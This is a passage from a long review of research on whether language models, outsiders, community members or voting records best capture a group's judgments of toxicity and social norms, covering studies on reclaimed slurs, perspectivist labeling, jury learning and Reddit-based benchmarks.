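| Women, giving their own verdicts | 30 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Perspective-takers, guessing about women | 32 | 28 | 27 | 27 |
| One model, asked repeatedly | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The last row assumes that the model's answers vary independently. The model is best if the evaluator can get at most four answers, though its lead at four is tiny. Members are best from five answers on.

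### One model estimate and a handful of members

Amin and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data. They gave the 120 comments to models of many sizes and asked what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each one toxic. They also recruited 97 non-binary people, some to give their own verdicts and some to guess the group's. For all three groups, a single estimate from the main GPT models they tested was more accurate than one person's guess. For women's verdicts, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts.

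That result is less impressive than it sounds. On a comment that divides women 60 to 40, the average of four women's verdicts is typically about 24 points off. The result therefore reflects how little an evaluator learns from three to five members as much as it reflects the model's ability. Still, many datasets rely on panels of that size, including ModelCitizens, which uses three members.

People predicted their own gender's verdicts better than the other gender's. The gap was largest for men's verdicts, which women predicted much worse than men did. Amin and colleagues suggest that outsiders picture the wrong sample of the group and also read the comment by their own standards, and that these two mistakes add up. If each mistake lowers a guess by 10 points, the guess is 20 points too low and its squared error is 0.04, twice the 0.02 from squaring each mistake separately and adding the results.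 This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the total error, so it can't show that the two mistakes occurred.

The human guessers may also have been more accurate than they appeared. About eight women guessed each comment's percentage for women, about eight men guessed it for men, and only three or four non-binary people guessed it for non-binary people. Amin and colleagues simulated larger panels by drawing repeatedly from these answers. A simulated panel of ten therefore can't be more accurate than the eight people in it, though ten separate people might be. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between one person and one model.

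Letting models reason at length before answering often made them less accurate. For example, Qwen3 32B predicted that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, reasoning that they were not the target, but 89% of the non-binary raters found it toxic. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, because the model begins by estimating what a group would say and ends up applying a definition of toxicity. The drift lowered estimates, which made models that had been guessing too high more accurate. A person who has studied a set of annotation guidelines could easily make the same mistake.

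### Narrower groups and smaller differences

To see where models fail, Amin and colleagues used DICES, a set of chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by more than 100 people. They asked the models how many college-educated people would call a conversation unsafe, then how many college-educated women, then how many college-educated Black or Latino women. The error rose at each step for all 16 models. It also tended to be higher for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with White ones.

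Some of this increase would appear even if the models were equally good at every step, because a narrower group has fewer raters and its average is less reliable. That can't be the whole explanation, because several models were more accurate about Generation Z men without education beyond high school than about Generation Z in general. Perhaps such men write a lot online. How much of a group's talk the model has read seems to matter more than how narrow the group is, and exposure to a group's talk also decides who passes in Collins's games.

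A low average error can hide a lack of knowledge about a particular group. If men and women mostly agree, a model can do well on both by estimating what people in general would say. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether guesses captured the difference between two groups on each comment. If 70% of men and 85% of non-binary people find a comment toxic, the correct difference is −15 points, and a model that gives the same estimate for both groups gets no credit.

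| Correlation between guessed and real differences | Men and women | Men and non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| People guessing about their own group | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| People guessing about the other group | 0.35 | not given |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning for men and women, high for men and non-binary people) | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The best models predicted the differences between men and women about as well as people did, and none of the gaps in performance was statistically significant. Outsiders had the highest correlation, although their estimates for each group separately were worse. People predicted the differences between men and non-binary people better than most models did, and only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close. Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people, but those two groups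 hardly disagreed.

The human advantage deserves some caution because even the people's correlation of 0.31 is modest, and the answer key for non-binary people used about 15 verdicts per comment, compared with 50 or more for women and men. On a comment that splits a group evenly, an average of 15 verdicts is typically off by about 13 points. People may also have done well without much insight into others. If each person reported something close to their own reaction, the real difference between the groups would show up in their guesses.

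### Everyday norms in the United States and elsewhere

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covers norms other than toxicity. The study combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. It also happened to have 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models had to predict each scenario's average rating.

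GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than at least 96% of participants, even with their answers rounded to whole numbers.

The participants gave their own ratings rather than predicting the group's, so someone who knew that most people disapprove of flirting in church but didn't mind it personally counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared standard to be. This is probably true for behavior like belching at a job interview, but less so for anything people argue about.

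The published figures allow a rough comparison between the models and a panel of people. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the typical uncertainty in the average implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, one person's rating is on average 1.6 points from the mean, and the average of six people's ratings is about 0.66 points from it. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 was off by 0.87, about the same as the average of three or four people's ratings. So a model that beats nearly every participant is about as accurate as the average of a handful of people's ratings.

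Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) show the same effect with choices instead of ratings in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They asked Americans and GPT-5.4 which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and found that GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. A model can do this without understanding individuals. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks the popular option matches a random person 70% of the time, while two random people match each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

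A fairer test gives people and models the same task. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a 2026 follow-up by Strimling's group, 320 people and six models estimated the norms for the 555 scenarios. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, and combinations of people and models did better than either alone.

Combining predictions helps most when their errors differ, but models tend to make similar errors. In the 2025 study, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Three of the four models badly underestimated how appropriate it is to read in church, presumably because participants thought of hymns and scripture while the models treated it as reading novels. Asking several models instead of one therefore leaves much of the formula's γV term in place.

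All of this concerns one country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, covering 150 scenarios. On average, the models underestimated differences between societies by more than half.

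The models' estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the estimates with the survey results across societies, and the average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. GPT-5 did well on kissing (0.62) and very badly on talking (0.07), perhaps because people write about cultural differences in kissing but seldom about when it is all right to talk. Prompting in local languages helped a little. None of the models reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

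The survey used convenience samples, mostly of students, but asking GPT-5 about students barely improved its accuracy. A person from one society might do no better than GPT-5 at guessing the norms of the other 89, but the study did not test this. Still, a member of each society has an obvious advantage in judging that society's norms, and an evaluator who sees a model do excellently on American norms may trust it too much on norms elsewhere.

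### Answers that sound like an outsider's

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked models to speak as members of a group instead of giving a percentage. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves. Others answered as they imagined a member of another group would, like the pretenders in Collins's games. Four models, including GPT-4, answered under the same identities. The researchers then used several measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to those of outsiders imagining them.

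For some groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. On a question about what it is like to be a member of the group, this was true in 23 of 24 combinations of model and measure for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision, and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person with opinions about immigration would probably give them without mentioning sight, though a sighted person might well imagine that blindness shapes someone's politics in this way.

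Wang and colleagues think the cause is in the training text. People rarely mention their own identity when they write about a topic such as immigration, so passages that contain "a blind person" are often by people who can see. The explanation also fits White Americans, who seldom describe themselves as White, although other people describe them that way. When the researchers used names such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man", the answers often moved closer to what members of the group had written, but still differed from it.

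The models dated from 2023, and newer ones might avoid remarks as clumsy as the one about the border. The effect was also absent when models and people did annotation tasks such as judging toxicity, because identity made little difference to the answers.

### An average, a spread and a reason

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different tasks. Suppose again that 40 of 100 regulars privately approve of the greeting with the slur. A model that estimates 40% has the average right. If the evaluator asks the same model to answer as each of the 100 regulars, it might answer "no" every time, since that is the likelier answer for each one, and the spread of opinion would disappear. Wang and colleagues call this flattening and attribute it to training that rewards models for producing the most likely text. Making the models' output more random reduced the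 problem but did not remove it.

The model could also give the wrong reasons, such as that the regulars who disapprove find the word hurtful, when in fact they are tired of newcomers using it to seem like they belong. A single regular would have been a poor source for the 40%, because one person can only answer yes or no. But that regular would probably have known about the newcomers.

Discussing the mixed record of models that play individual people, Amin and colleagues similarly note that doing this well requires the whole distribution of a group's verdicts, while their own test required only the mean. They also cite Meister and colleagues, who found that models describe a range of opinions more accurately than they act it out. Evaluators who need a percentage should therefore ask a model for it directly, but they still have to ask members why a reply would annoy people or whether two factions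 disagree about it.

### Speaking for a group

Even a perfectly accurate prediction might not be an acceptable substitute for asking the group. Wang and colleagues object that a model answering as a member of a marginalized group continues a long practice of outsiders speaking for such groups. In their example, relatives and caretakers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people have asked for inclusion and less stigma. Researchers have also studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, although a newly blindfolded person doesn't get around the way a blind person does.

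These examples are partly about accuracy, since the outsiders got things wrong. The harder case is when the model is right. Suppose a company bans the greeting because a model correctly estimates that 60% of regulars disapprove of it. The regulars could still complain that nobody consulted them. If they had discussed the question first, some might have changed their minds, which would have changed the percentage.

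Amin and colleagues write that their results are not a reason to replace participation, and that in high-stakes settings a direct decision by the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy. Their claim is only about which source best estimates an average, and they recommend regular checks by people even where models do well. They warn that a model which gives the same wrong answer every time can entrench that answer. Duan and colleagues, who tested only human guessers, also say they don't want guesses to replace members' own verdicts.

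The reply is reasonable for research, where an estimate is often enough. It is less satisfying for moderation, where a company would use the estimate to decide what members may say to each other. A cheap estimate also gives the company a reason to stop asking members, and it would then lose its means of noticing mistakes. Amin and colleagues needed non-binary people's own verdicts to discover that most models misjudge the contrast between men and non-binary people.

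## What should an evaluation do when insiders disagree?

Using community members as judges doesn't settle a question on which the members disagree. If the forum's regulars split 60 to 40 over the greeting with the slur, hiring more of them will measure the split more precisely but won't remove it. Chance and colleagues studied such disagreement by using only insiders as raters and measuring how much the raters agreed about slurs that some members of their group have reclaimed.

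### How far insiders agreed about reclaimed slurs

In the study, LGBTQIA+ raters judged texts containing the f-word (a slur for gay men), women judged texts containing the b-word, and Black raters judged texts containing the n-word. The researchers collected about 12,000 posts, added texts from existing hate speech datasets, and picked 100 texts per slur that a classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. They recruited through three networks for AI researchers (Queer in AI, Women in ML and Black in AI) and deliberately gave the raters no training.

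Raters first assumed that the author belonged to the group and labeled the use of the word as *pride* reclamation, *insular* reclamation, or neither. In pride reclamation, members use the word to express pride in the group, and it becomes an acceptable name, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, members use it as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains generally unacceptable. Raters then judged whether the use was derogatory and whom it was aimed at. Finally, they decided whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if the author was a member of the group, and whether they would if the author was not.

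| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Agreement on the kind of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Agreement on whether the use is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Agreement on reporting, if the author is a member | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on reporting, if the author is not a member | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Verdicts in favor of reporting, if the author is a member | 29% | 41% | 24% |
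| Verdicts in favor of reporting, if the author is not a member | 56% | 56% | 54% |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. The percentages follow from the paper's counts.)

The raters were clearly stricter with outsiders than with members, so they had something like a shared norm about who may use these slurs. But they disagreed about which posts broke it. For each slur, all the raters agreed on the kind of reclamation in only 3–7% of texts, and in nearly all of those they agreed that there was none.

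An alpha of −0.06 means the raters agreed slightly less than chance would predict, which can happen when each rater follows a different simple rule. If three of the six wanted to report every outsider who used the n-word and the other three wanted to report none, every post would split the panel in half, and alpha would be about −0.2. Each rater would be consistent, and rating more posts would not bring them closer to agreement. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

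Some of the disagreement came from missing context, since raters saw only the text. One post joked that women wanted "a lemonade moment". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense, and they labeled it differently. Raters also left blank about 12% of the answers about the b-word, sometimes because the post was about an actual dog or contained a slur for a group they didn't belong to.

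In interviews, seven of the raters described different personal histories with the words. Those who knew the b-word from outside the United States described it as a more straightforward attack on women. One rater found the English f-word more "chic" than the equivalents in their own language. A trans rater did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging mainly to gay men who are not trans. A study that recruits "LGBTQIA+ people" counts this rater as an insider, although by their own account they are an outsider to the word.

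Chance and colleagues conclude that membership alone doesn't produce a reliable answer key. Their evidence is good for broad identity groups, but weaker for a community like a forum, where regulars talk every day and can correct each other. The raters in the study may never have met. The panels were also small, and AI researchers are hardly typical of the groups, as the paper acknowledges. The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show whether insiders agreed more than other people would have.

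The researchers also compared the raters with Perspective API. They averaged the absolute difference between the share of raters who would report each text and the tool's "identity attack" score. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when the author was a member and 0.14 when not. The corresponding gaps were 0.18 and 0.22 for the b-word, and 0.31 and 0.30 for the f-word. Chance and colleagues infer that the tool in effect treats people who write the n-word as outsiders, so it probably suppresses Black users' reclaimed speech.

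That seems right, but the low figure of 0.14 doesn't mean the tool judged outsiders' posts well. Raters' verdicts on those posts scattered around 54% almost at random. By a rough calculation, a program that gave every post a score of 0.54 would have had an average gap of about 0.15. Some individual errors were easier to interpret. The tool scored a remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once far too high because it used the British slang for cigarettes. A post in which someone used the b-word to tell another person they had never played sports was scored far too low.

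### From noise to perspectives

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement among raters as measurement error. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes this view, in which each item has one true label and averaging the raters' judgments cancels their mistakes. Aroyo and Welty (2015) questioned whether crowdsourced labels have a single truth behind them. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) named the alternative perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that variation can also reflect subjectivity or several plausible answers, and that it affects how researchers train and evaluate models.

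Basile and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism from strong. Weak perspectivists collect many labels per item but reduce them to one, while strong perspectivists keep all the labels throughout training and testing. One weak method uses at least 12 raters and discards any item without a statistically significant majority. With 12 raters and the usual 5% threshold, at least 10 must agree, so an evaluator using this method would probably discard the greeting. The remaining test would look very reliable because it would contain only questions on which members agree.

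An evaluation can keep every label even when a question has a right answer. Basile and colleagues apply perspectivism to medicine too, where specialists grading slides of ovarian cancer reached a kappa of only 0.25. A tumor presumably has only one correct grade, but a doctor may still want to know that specialists disagree about it. Fleisig and colleagues go further and claim that sometimes there is no ground truth. The question may leave too much open, or reasonable people may understand it fully and still differ.

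How an evaluation should treat disagreement about a community norm depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is how many regulars privately approve of the greeting, 60% is the right answer. If the question is what the written rules require, a split more likely means that some people have misread them. If the question is what the forum's single standard is, a split could mean that it doesn't have one, and statistical tests can help check this.

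### Training a model on every label

The simplest way to keep disagreement in the training data is to use proportions. If 60 of 100 regulars find the greeting acceptable, the training example records 0.6 and 0.4 instead of "acceptable". The model produces its own estimate q of the share who would accept it, and training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy,

−[0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)],

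which is lowest when q is 0.6. Training on the majority label would push q toward 1.

Proportions preserve how many people disagreed but not who they were. To keep that information, researchers can train one network to process the text and give it a separate output for each rater. Each output learns only from the items its rater labeled. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that this becomes impractical when thousands of raters each label a few items. A more compact design represents each rater by a list of numbers called an embedding and learns how raters and texts interact. If two raters have similar labeling habits, the model can use what it learned from one to predict the other's labels.

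Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, add a way to turn these predictions into a decision:

1. They train a model to predict how each individual rater would score a comment for toxicity, using the text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to. Their data has 107,620 comments, each scored from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280.
2. A developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying traits, such as six women and six men, or by naming individual raters.
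3. For each new comment, the system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury.
4. The median of these averages is the verdict. The developer also sees how many of the juries would have decided differently.

The jurors never see the new comment, so jury learning predicts each vote. Its predictions differed from the scores individual raters gave by an average of 0.61 points. A conventional model, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, was off by 0.90. A version given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals, which is consistent with Orlikowski and colleagues' later results. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 points with the conventional model to 0.65 with jury learning.

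Gordon and colleagues tested whether the choice of jury matters by asking 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an invented platform. In the 16 usable responses, non-White jurors' share of seats was 2.9 times their share of the original rater pool, and non-binary jurors' share of seats was 31.5 times their share of the pool. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. Nobody had an independent standard for judging these comments, so the result shows that the moderators' choices affected the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better.

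The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic when its average score is above 1, and regulars would give the greeting 0.6 on average while newcomers would give it 1.6. A jury of eight regulars and four newcomers averages 0.93, so the greeting does not count as toxic. Replacing one regular with a newcomer raises the average to 1.02, and the verdict changes to toxic. The developer can then see that the verdict depends on a single seat, which an ordinary classifier would not show.

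### Scoring a prediction when members split 60 to 40

If the answer key records a split, the evaluator also needs a different way to score models. Suppose 60% of regulars find the greeting acceptable and a model predicts that percentage. Accuracy measures only whether the model predicts the right majority, while a distributional measure compares the predicted split with the real one. The simplest distributional measure is *total variation*, which for two labels is the gap between the predicted and real shares. Chance and colleagues averaged this gap over their texts.

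| Predicted share who find it acceptable | Accuracy | Total variation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Right | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 60% | Right | 0 | 0.67 |
| 45% | Wrong | 0.15 | 0.72 |

Measured by accuracy, the model that predicts 95% approval scores the same as the one that predicts the split exactly, and both score higher than the model that predicts 45%. But 45% is much closer to the actual approval rate than 95%. A moderator who relied on the 95% prediction would be surprised when four in ten regulars objected.

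Distributional measures need more raters than most datasets have. With six raters, the observed share differs from the share in the whole group by about 17 points on average when the true split is 60 to 40, so a perfect prediction would appear wrong by that much. ModelCitizens, with three insiders per post, cannot record a 60–40 split. A model can also predict the right percentages but assign the views to the wrong people. If the older regulars accept the greeting and the newer ones object, a model that predicts the reverse could still score perfectly.

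Fleisig and colleagues report that most perspectivist papers still score their models against majority labels. They think this is partly because a model usually has to produce one output, and researchers have few ways to judge that output except by comparing it with a majority label. When insiders are split over a greeting, a moderator can't partly delete it, but can respond to the split by hiding the post behind a warning or sending it to a person for review.

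### Whose ratings do these models predict well?

One reason to model raters individually is to keep the majority's judgments from hiding everyone else's. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measured how often each rater disagreed with others who labeled the same texts. The algorithms made larger errors for raters who disagreed more often.

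When a rater's disagreement was one standard deviation above the average for the dataset, the squared error was higher by 0.025, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. On a five-point scale, this would turn a typical error of 1 point into one of about 1.2 points. The number of labels a rater had supplied made no significant difference. So labeling more posts may not make predictions more accurate for a regular with unusual views, though the study only observed existing data and didn't test the effect of adding labels.

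This is awkward for methods meant to protect minority views, but part of it may have nothing to do with views. Raters who click at random also disagree with the others, and no algorithm could predict their answers. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the original researchers to remove such raters. The study also left out large language models, which cost too much in early trials and predicted no better.

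### Carelessness, prejudice and the choice of jury

Critics of perspectivism can object that it lets careless labels pass as perspectives. To tell the two apart, Fleisig and colleagues mention control items on which no reasonable person could disagree, checks on how long people took, and comparisons between answers that should be consistent. An evaluator can also ask the same question twice, but even honest raters often change their answers. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In preliminary trials for *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset for detecting prejudice against autistic people, annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged −0.06, about the level expected by chance.

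Inconsistent answers can make a united group look divided. If a person's two answers to the same item differ 25% of the time because of random slips, each answer has about a 15% chance of being a slip. A group whose members all approved of the greeting would then seem to split 85 to 15. Slips this common would not fully explain an observed split of 60 to 40, because the real split would still be about 64 to 36. Repeating a few items is therefore an easy way to find out how much of a split is real.

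A rater can also be attentive, consistent and prejudiced. A rater who marks every mention of a gay couple as toxic would pass all these checks, and a dataset that keeps every label would preserve that verdict as one more viewpoint. If the question is about the forum's norms and the rater isn't a member, the verdict is no evidence of those norms. If the members share a prejudice, an accurate description of their norm has to include it. The evaluator can report that norm without recommending that a product follow it.

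Removing everyone whose answers are far from the average would be a poor solution. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse the statistical meaning of "bias", distance from the right value, with the social one, prejudice. A rater who belongs to the affected community may be far from the average because they understand a post better than the others do. In that case the average may be the prejudiced answer. Asking raters for their reasons would help to distinguish such a rater from a prejudiced one, though someone would still have to judge the reasons.

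Keeping all the labels also leaves open whose labels should decide, and in jury learning the developer makes that choice. Gordon and colleagues accept this and say that developers have a responsibility to choose openly. They also point out that an ordinary dataset has an implicit jury. The annotators in their dataset were 74% White, and nobody had chosen that as the right composition for judging toxicity. This is a good defense against the charge that jury learning introduces favoritism, but jury learning also makes favoritism easier, because developers can try different juries until one gives the verdict they want. Developers could guard against this by fixing the jury before seeing any verdicts and publishing how other plausible juries would have voted.

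Developers can also choose jurors only by traits that the dataset records. Gordon and colleagues' data includes gender, race, politics and age, but not whether someone has spent ten years in a particular forum. In their hypothetical example, the founder of a social network lets members try out different juries and agree on one. This gives the community a say if the members who take part are reasonably typical of the rest.

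### Who is in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò has argued that the insiders who are consulted usually aren't representative of their group. In a 2020 essay, *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, and later in his book *Elite Capture*, he accepts the main ideas of standpoint theory, including that marginalized people are often better placed to know certain things. But he objects to deferring to whichever members of a marginalized group happen to be present, which is a common way of acting on those ideas.

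Táíwò argues that people don't get into seminar rooms, newsrooms or committees at random. Members of a group who do get in tend to have more education, money or connections than the rest. Deferring to them lets the most advantaged members speak for people whose lives they may not know well, even if it feels like listening to the group. It can also put unfair pressure on them, and it lets everyone else avoid responsibility for working out what is true. Táíwò adds that suffering doesn't reliably make people wise.

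The argument applies well to annotation. Chance and colleagues' raters belonged to networks for AI researchers, and the people who wrote questions for the Indian health benchmark described earlier were nearly all university-educated. An evaluator who reports that "Black annotators" or "Indian users" approved of a model's answers may be describing a small and unusual part of that group.

Outsiders would not necessarily do better, because they passed through similar filters and also lack the members' knowledge. The argument is more useful as a reason to look harder for missing members and to check what the available ones say. Táíwò's example of a better approach is Flint, Michigan, where residents whose tap water contained lead worked with scientists to test it. The residents knew from experience that something was wrong, and the measurements helped them prove it to officials who had dismissed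 them.

### Letting raters talk it over

Evaluators can also try to find out why raters disagree before deciding how to handle it. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) describes a project, led by an autistic researcher, in which six annotators labeled Twitter and Reddit posts about autism. Four of the annotators were neurodivergent, a term that covers autism, ADHD and other differences in how people think, but Rizvi doesn't say how many were autistic.

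After each round, the annotators met to discuss the sentences that had divided them most. The researchers didn't show them the agreement scores, to avoid influencing the discussion, and used what they heard to revise the labels and instructions. The annotators started with three labels: "explicitly ableist", "implicitly ableist" and "not ableist", where ableism means prejudice against disabled people. They asked for finer distinctions at first, but by the end they preferred two labels, anti-autistic or not.

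The discussions showed that the annotators had been doing the task in different ways. Some looked for slurs, some tried to work out whether the writer was autistic, and others considered how much harm a sentence might do. More than half of the difficult sentences needed more context. One mentioned a state bill by its number, and another sympathized with someone who had run a bad race for Autism Speaks, a charity that many autistic activists oppose. Annotators also changed their minds. After discussing the idea that there is one normal kind of brain, they decided that a sentence describing autistic children's responses as "atypical" was explicitly, not just implicitly, ableist.

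Agreement rose from −0.3 in the first round to 0.2 in the second and eventually to a moderate level. It's unclear how much of this came from the discussions, because the labels, instructions and sentences also changed. Some of it may have been conformity. In groups, annotators felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" and preferred to call it "unrelated". Rizvi also warns that two labels may be too few. If annotators can't tell who wrote a reclaimed slur, they may mark it as anti-autistic, and a moderation system trained on their labels would censor autistic people.

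The project's later dataset, AUTALIC, applies several of these lessons. It contains 2,400 sentences from Reddit, each shown with the sentences around it. Three trained annotators labeled each one, and the dataset keeps all their labels. Annotators could ask for more context instead of answering yes or no, and could change a label later.

An evaluator could treat the greeting the same way. The regulars would give their verdicts privately, read and discuss the whole thread, and then give their verdicts privately again. If a 60–40 split became 90–10, many of them had probably misunderstood the post or the question, though some may have given in to the others. If it stayed at 60–40, the regulars really disagree, and the answer key should record that.

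## Can a community's votes and moderation decisions stand in for a judge?

Asking regulars for their verdicts takes time and goodwill, but they have already left a long record of what they upvoted, answered, reported and deleted. An evaluator who takes the answer key from this record doesn't have to recruit anyone, and the record captures what people did while using the forum rather than how they filled in a form. But an upvote doesn't show why someone gave it. Someone might upvote a greeting that contains a slur because it is acceptable, because it is funny or because a friend wrote it.

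### From a comment's score to an answer key

Lin and Wei built CommunityBench's 12,149 items from posts in 6,919 subreddits. Each item has a post, a profile of the community and about four comments on the post. In one task, a model picks the comment the community liked best. In another, it predicts how the community's preference divides among the comments.

Reddit doesn't publish the votes needed for this. It gives each comment's net score, s = U − D, where U is the number of upvotes and D the number of downvotes. It also gives r, the share of votes on the whole post that were upvotes. A comment with a score of 5 could have 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. Lin and Wei estimate U and D from s and r, and then smooth the result by adding k₀ imaginary votes, divided in the same proportion as the votes on the post:

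estimated upvote share = (α₀ + U) / (α₀ + β₀ + U + D), with α₀ = r·k₀ and β₀ = (1 − r)·k₀.

A comment's share of the community's preference is its α₀ + U divided by the total for all the comments.

The main text doesn't explain how to get U and D. The simplest way is to assume that every comment has the same upvote share as the post, so that U + D = s / (2r − 1). Suppose 80% of the votes on a post are upvotes and k₀ is 10, which adds 8 upvotes and 2 downvotes to each comment:

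| Net score | Estimated upvotes | Estimated downvotes | Upvotes after smoothing | Share of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 10 | 48 | 48% |
| 12 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 24% |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 16% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 12% |

Without the imaginary votes, the top comment would have 59%.

No method of this kind can detect a controversial comment, because s and r are the only inputs, so two comments under the same post with the same score always get the same estimate. If the top comment used the reclaimed slur and had 100 upvotes and 70 downvotes, the estimate would still be 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes. The 48% also isn't the share of members who preferred the comment, since one person can upvote all four comments and most readers probably vote on none.

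DeepSeek-V3 picked the most popular comment 40% of the time, the best result among the 17 models, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models were worse at ranking the comments, and the best rank correlation with the community's order was 0.17. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the estimated shares, but its rank correlation was only 0.01. It probably gave the comments nearly equal shares, which are seldom far off when smoothing has already made the estimated shares more equal.

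Newer models might do better, but the main text gives no score for community members, so it is hard to say how much better anyone could do. Lin and Wei removed sets of comments with tied scores but don't mention a minimum margin, so a single vote could decide which answer is correct. They found that models did worse on small subreddits, which they connect with how little data those communities produce. Small subreddits also have fewer votes, which presumably makes their answer keys less reliable.

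### Popular comments as a community's reaction

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, tested whether models could react to news as particular communities had. They collected Reddit posts from 2020 that linked to articles about COVID-19, and treated up to five of the highest-scoring direct replies to each post as the community's reaction. Their benchmark, CARE, contains 9,947 of these replies from 207 subreddits. GPT-5 labeled each reply with a tone, such as "sarcastic", and the researchers sorted the tones into positive, negative and neutral or mixed attitudes.

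Two Gemini models then wrote one comment per post. The table shows how often a comment's attitude matched the community's and how strongly the attitudes correlated across posts.

| Source of the comment | Attitude match | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A tone chosen at random | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, not told the subreddit | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not told the subreddit | 0.63 | 0.27 |
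| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, told the subreddit | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| The single most upvoted real comment | 0.68 | 0.57 |

By the first measure, the models were nearly as typical of the community as its most popular comment, even though that comment had an advantage because it was part of the answer key. The models did less well on the second measure, tending to be too negative about news that the community had not taken badly. A model that predicts complaints will often be right about reactions to a pandemic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 without being told which community it was imitating, so a score of 0.63 is weak evidence that a model has any information about a particular community.

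The figure of 0.68 means that in about a third of cases, even the most upvoted comment had a different attitude from the community's reaction as a whole. An answer key based only on the top comment may therefore differ from one based on five comments.

Naming the subreddit improved Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's match with the community's tone in 95 subreddits and worsened it in 75. Wen and colleagues decline to say what distinguishes the two sets, because they don't know enough about all 207 communities. Their restraint is sensible, but it shows a limit of the method. Although the researchers could score a model without consulting insiders, they needed insiders to explain the scores.

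Members chose the replies by voting, but GPT-5, an outsider, labeled what the replies meant. 96.6% of its labels passed a manual check, though a checker who doesn't know a forum could easily accept "hostile" as the tone of an affectionate insult.

### Accepted or merely typical?

Gerard and Volkova rely less on individual votes. Their method, Density-Guided Response Optimization, assumes that the replies a community accepts resemble one another:

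1. A program turns every past post and reply into an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. For a new post, it finds the past posts most like it, usually 150 of them.
3. It scores a possible reply by how closely it resembles the replies to those posts. Replies in a crowded region score high.
4. It treats the higher-scoring of two replies as the one the community prefers, and trains a language model on many such pairs.

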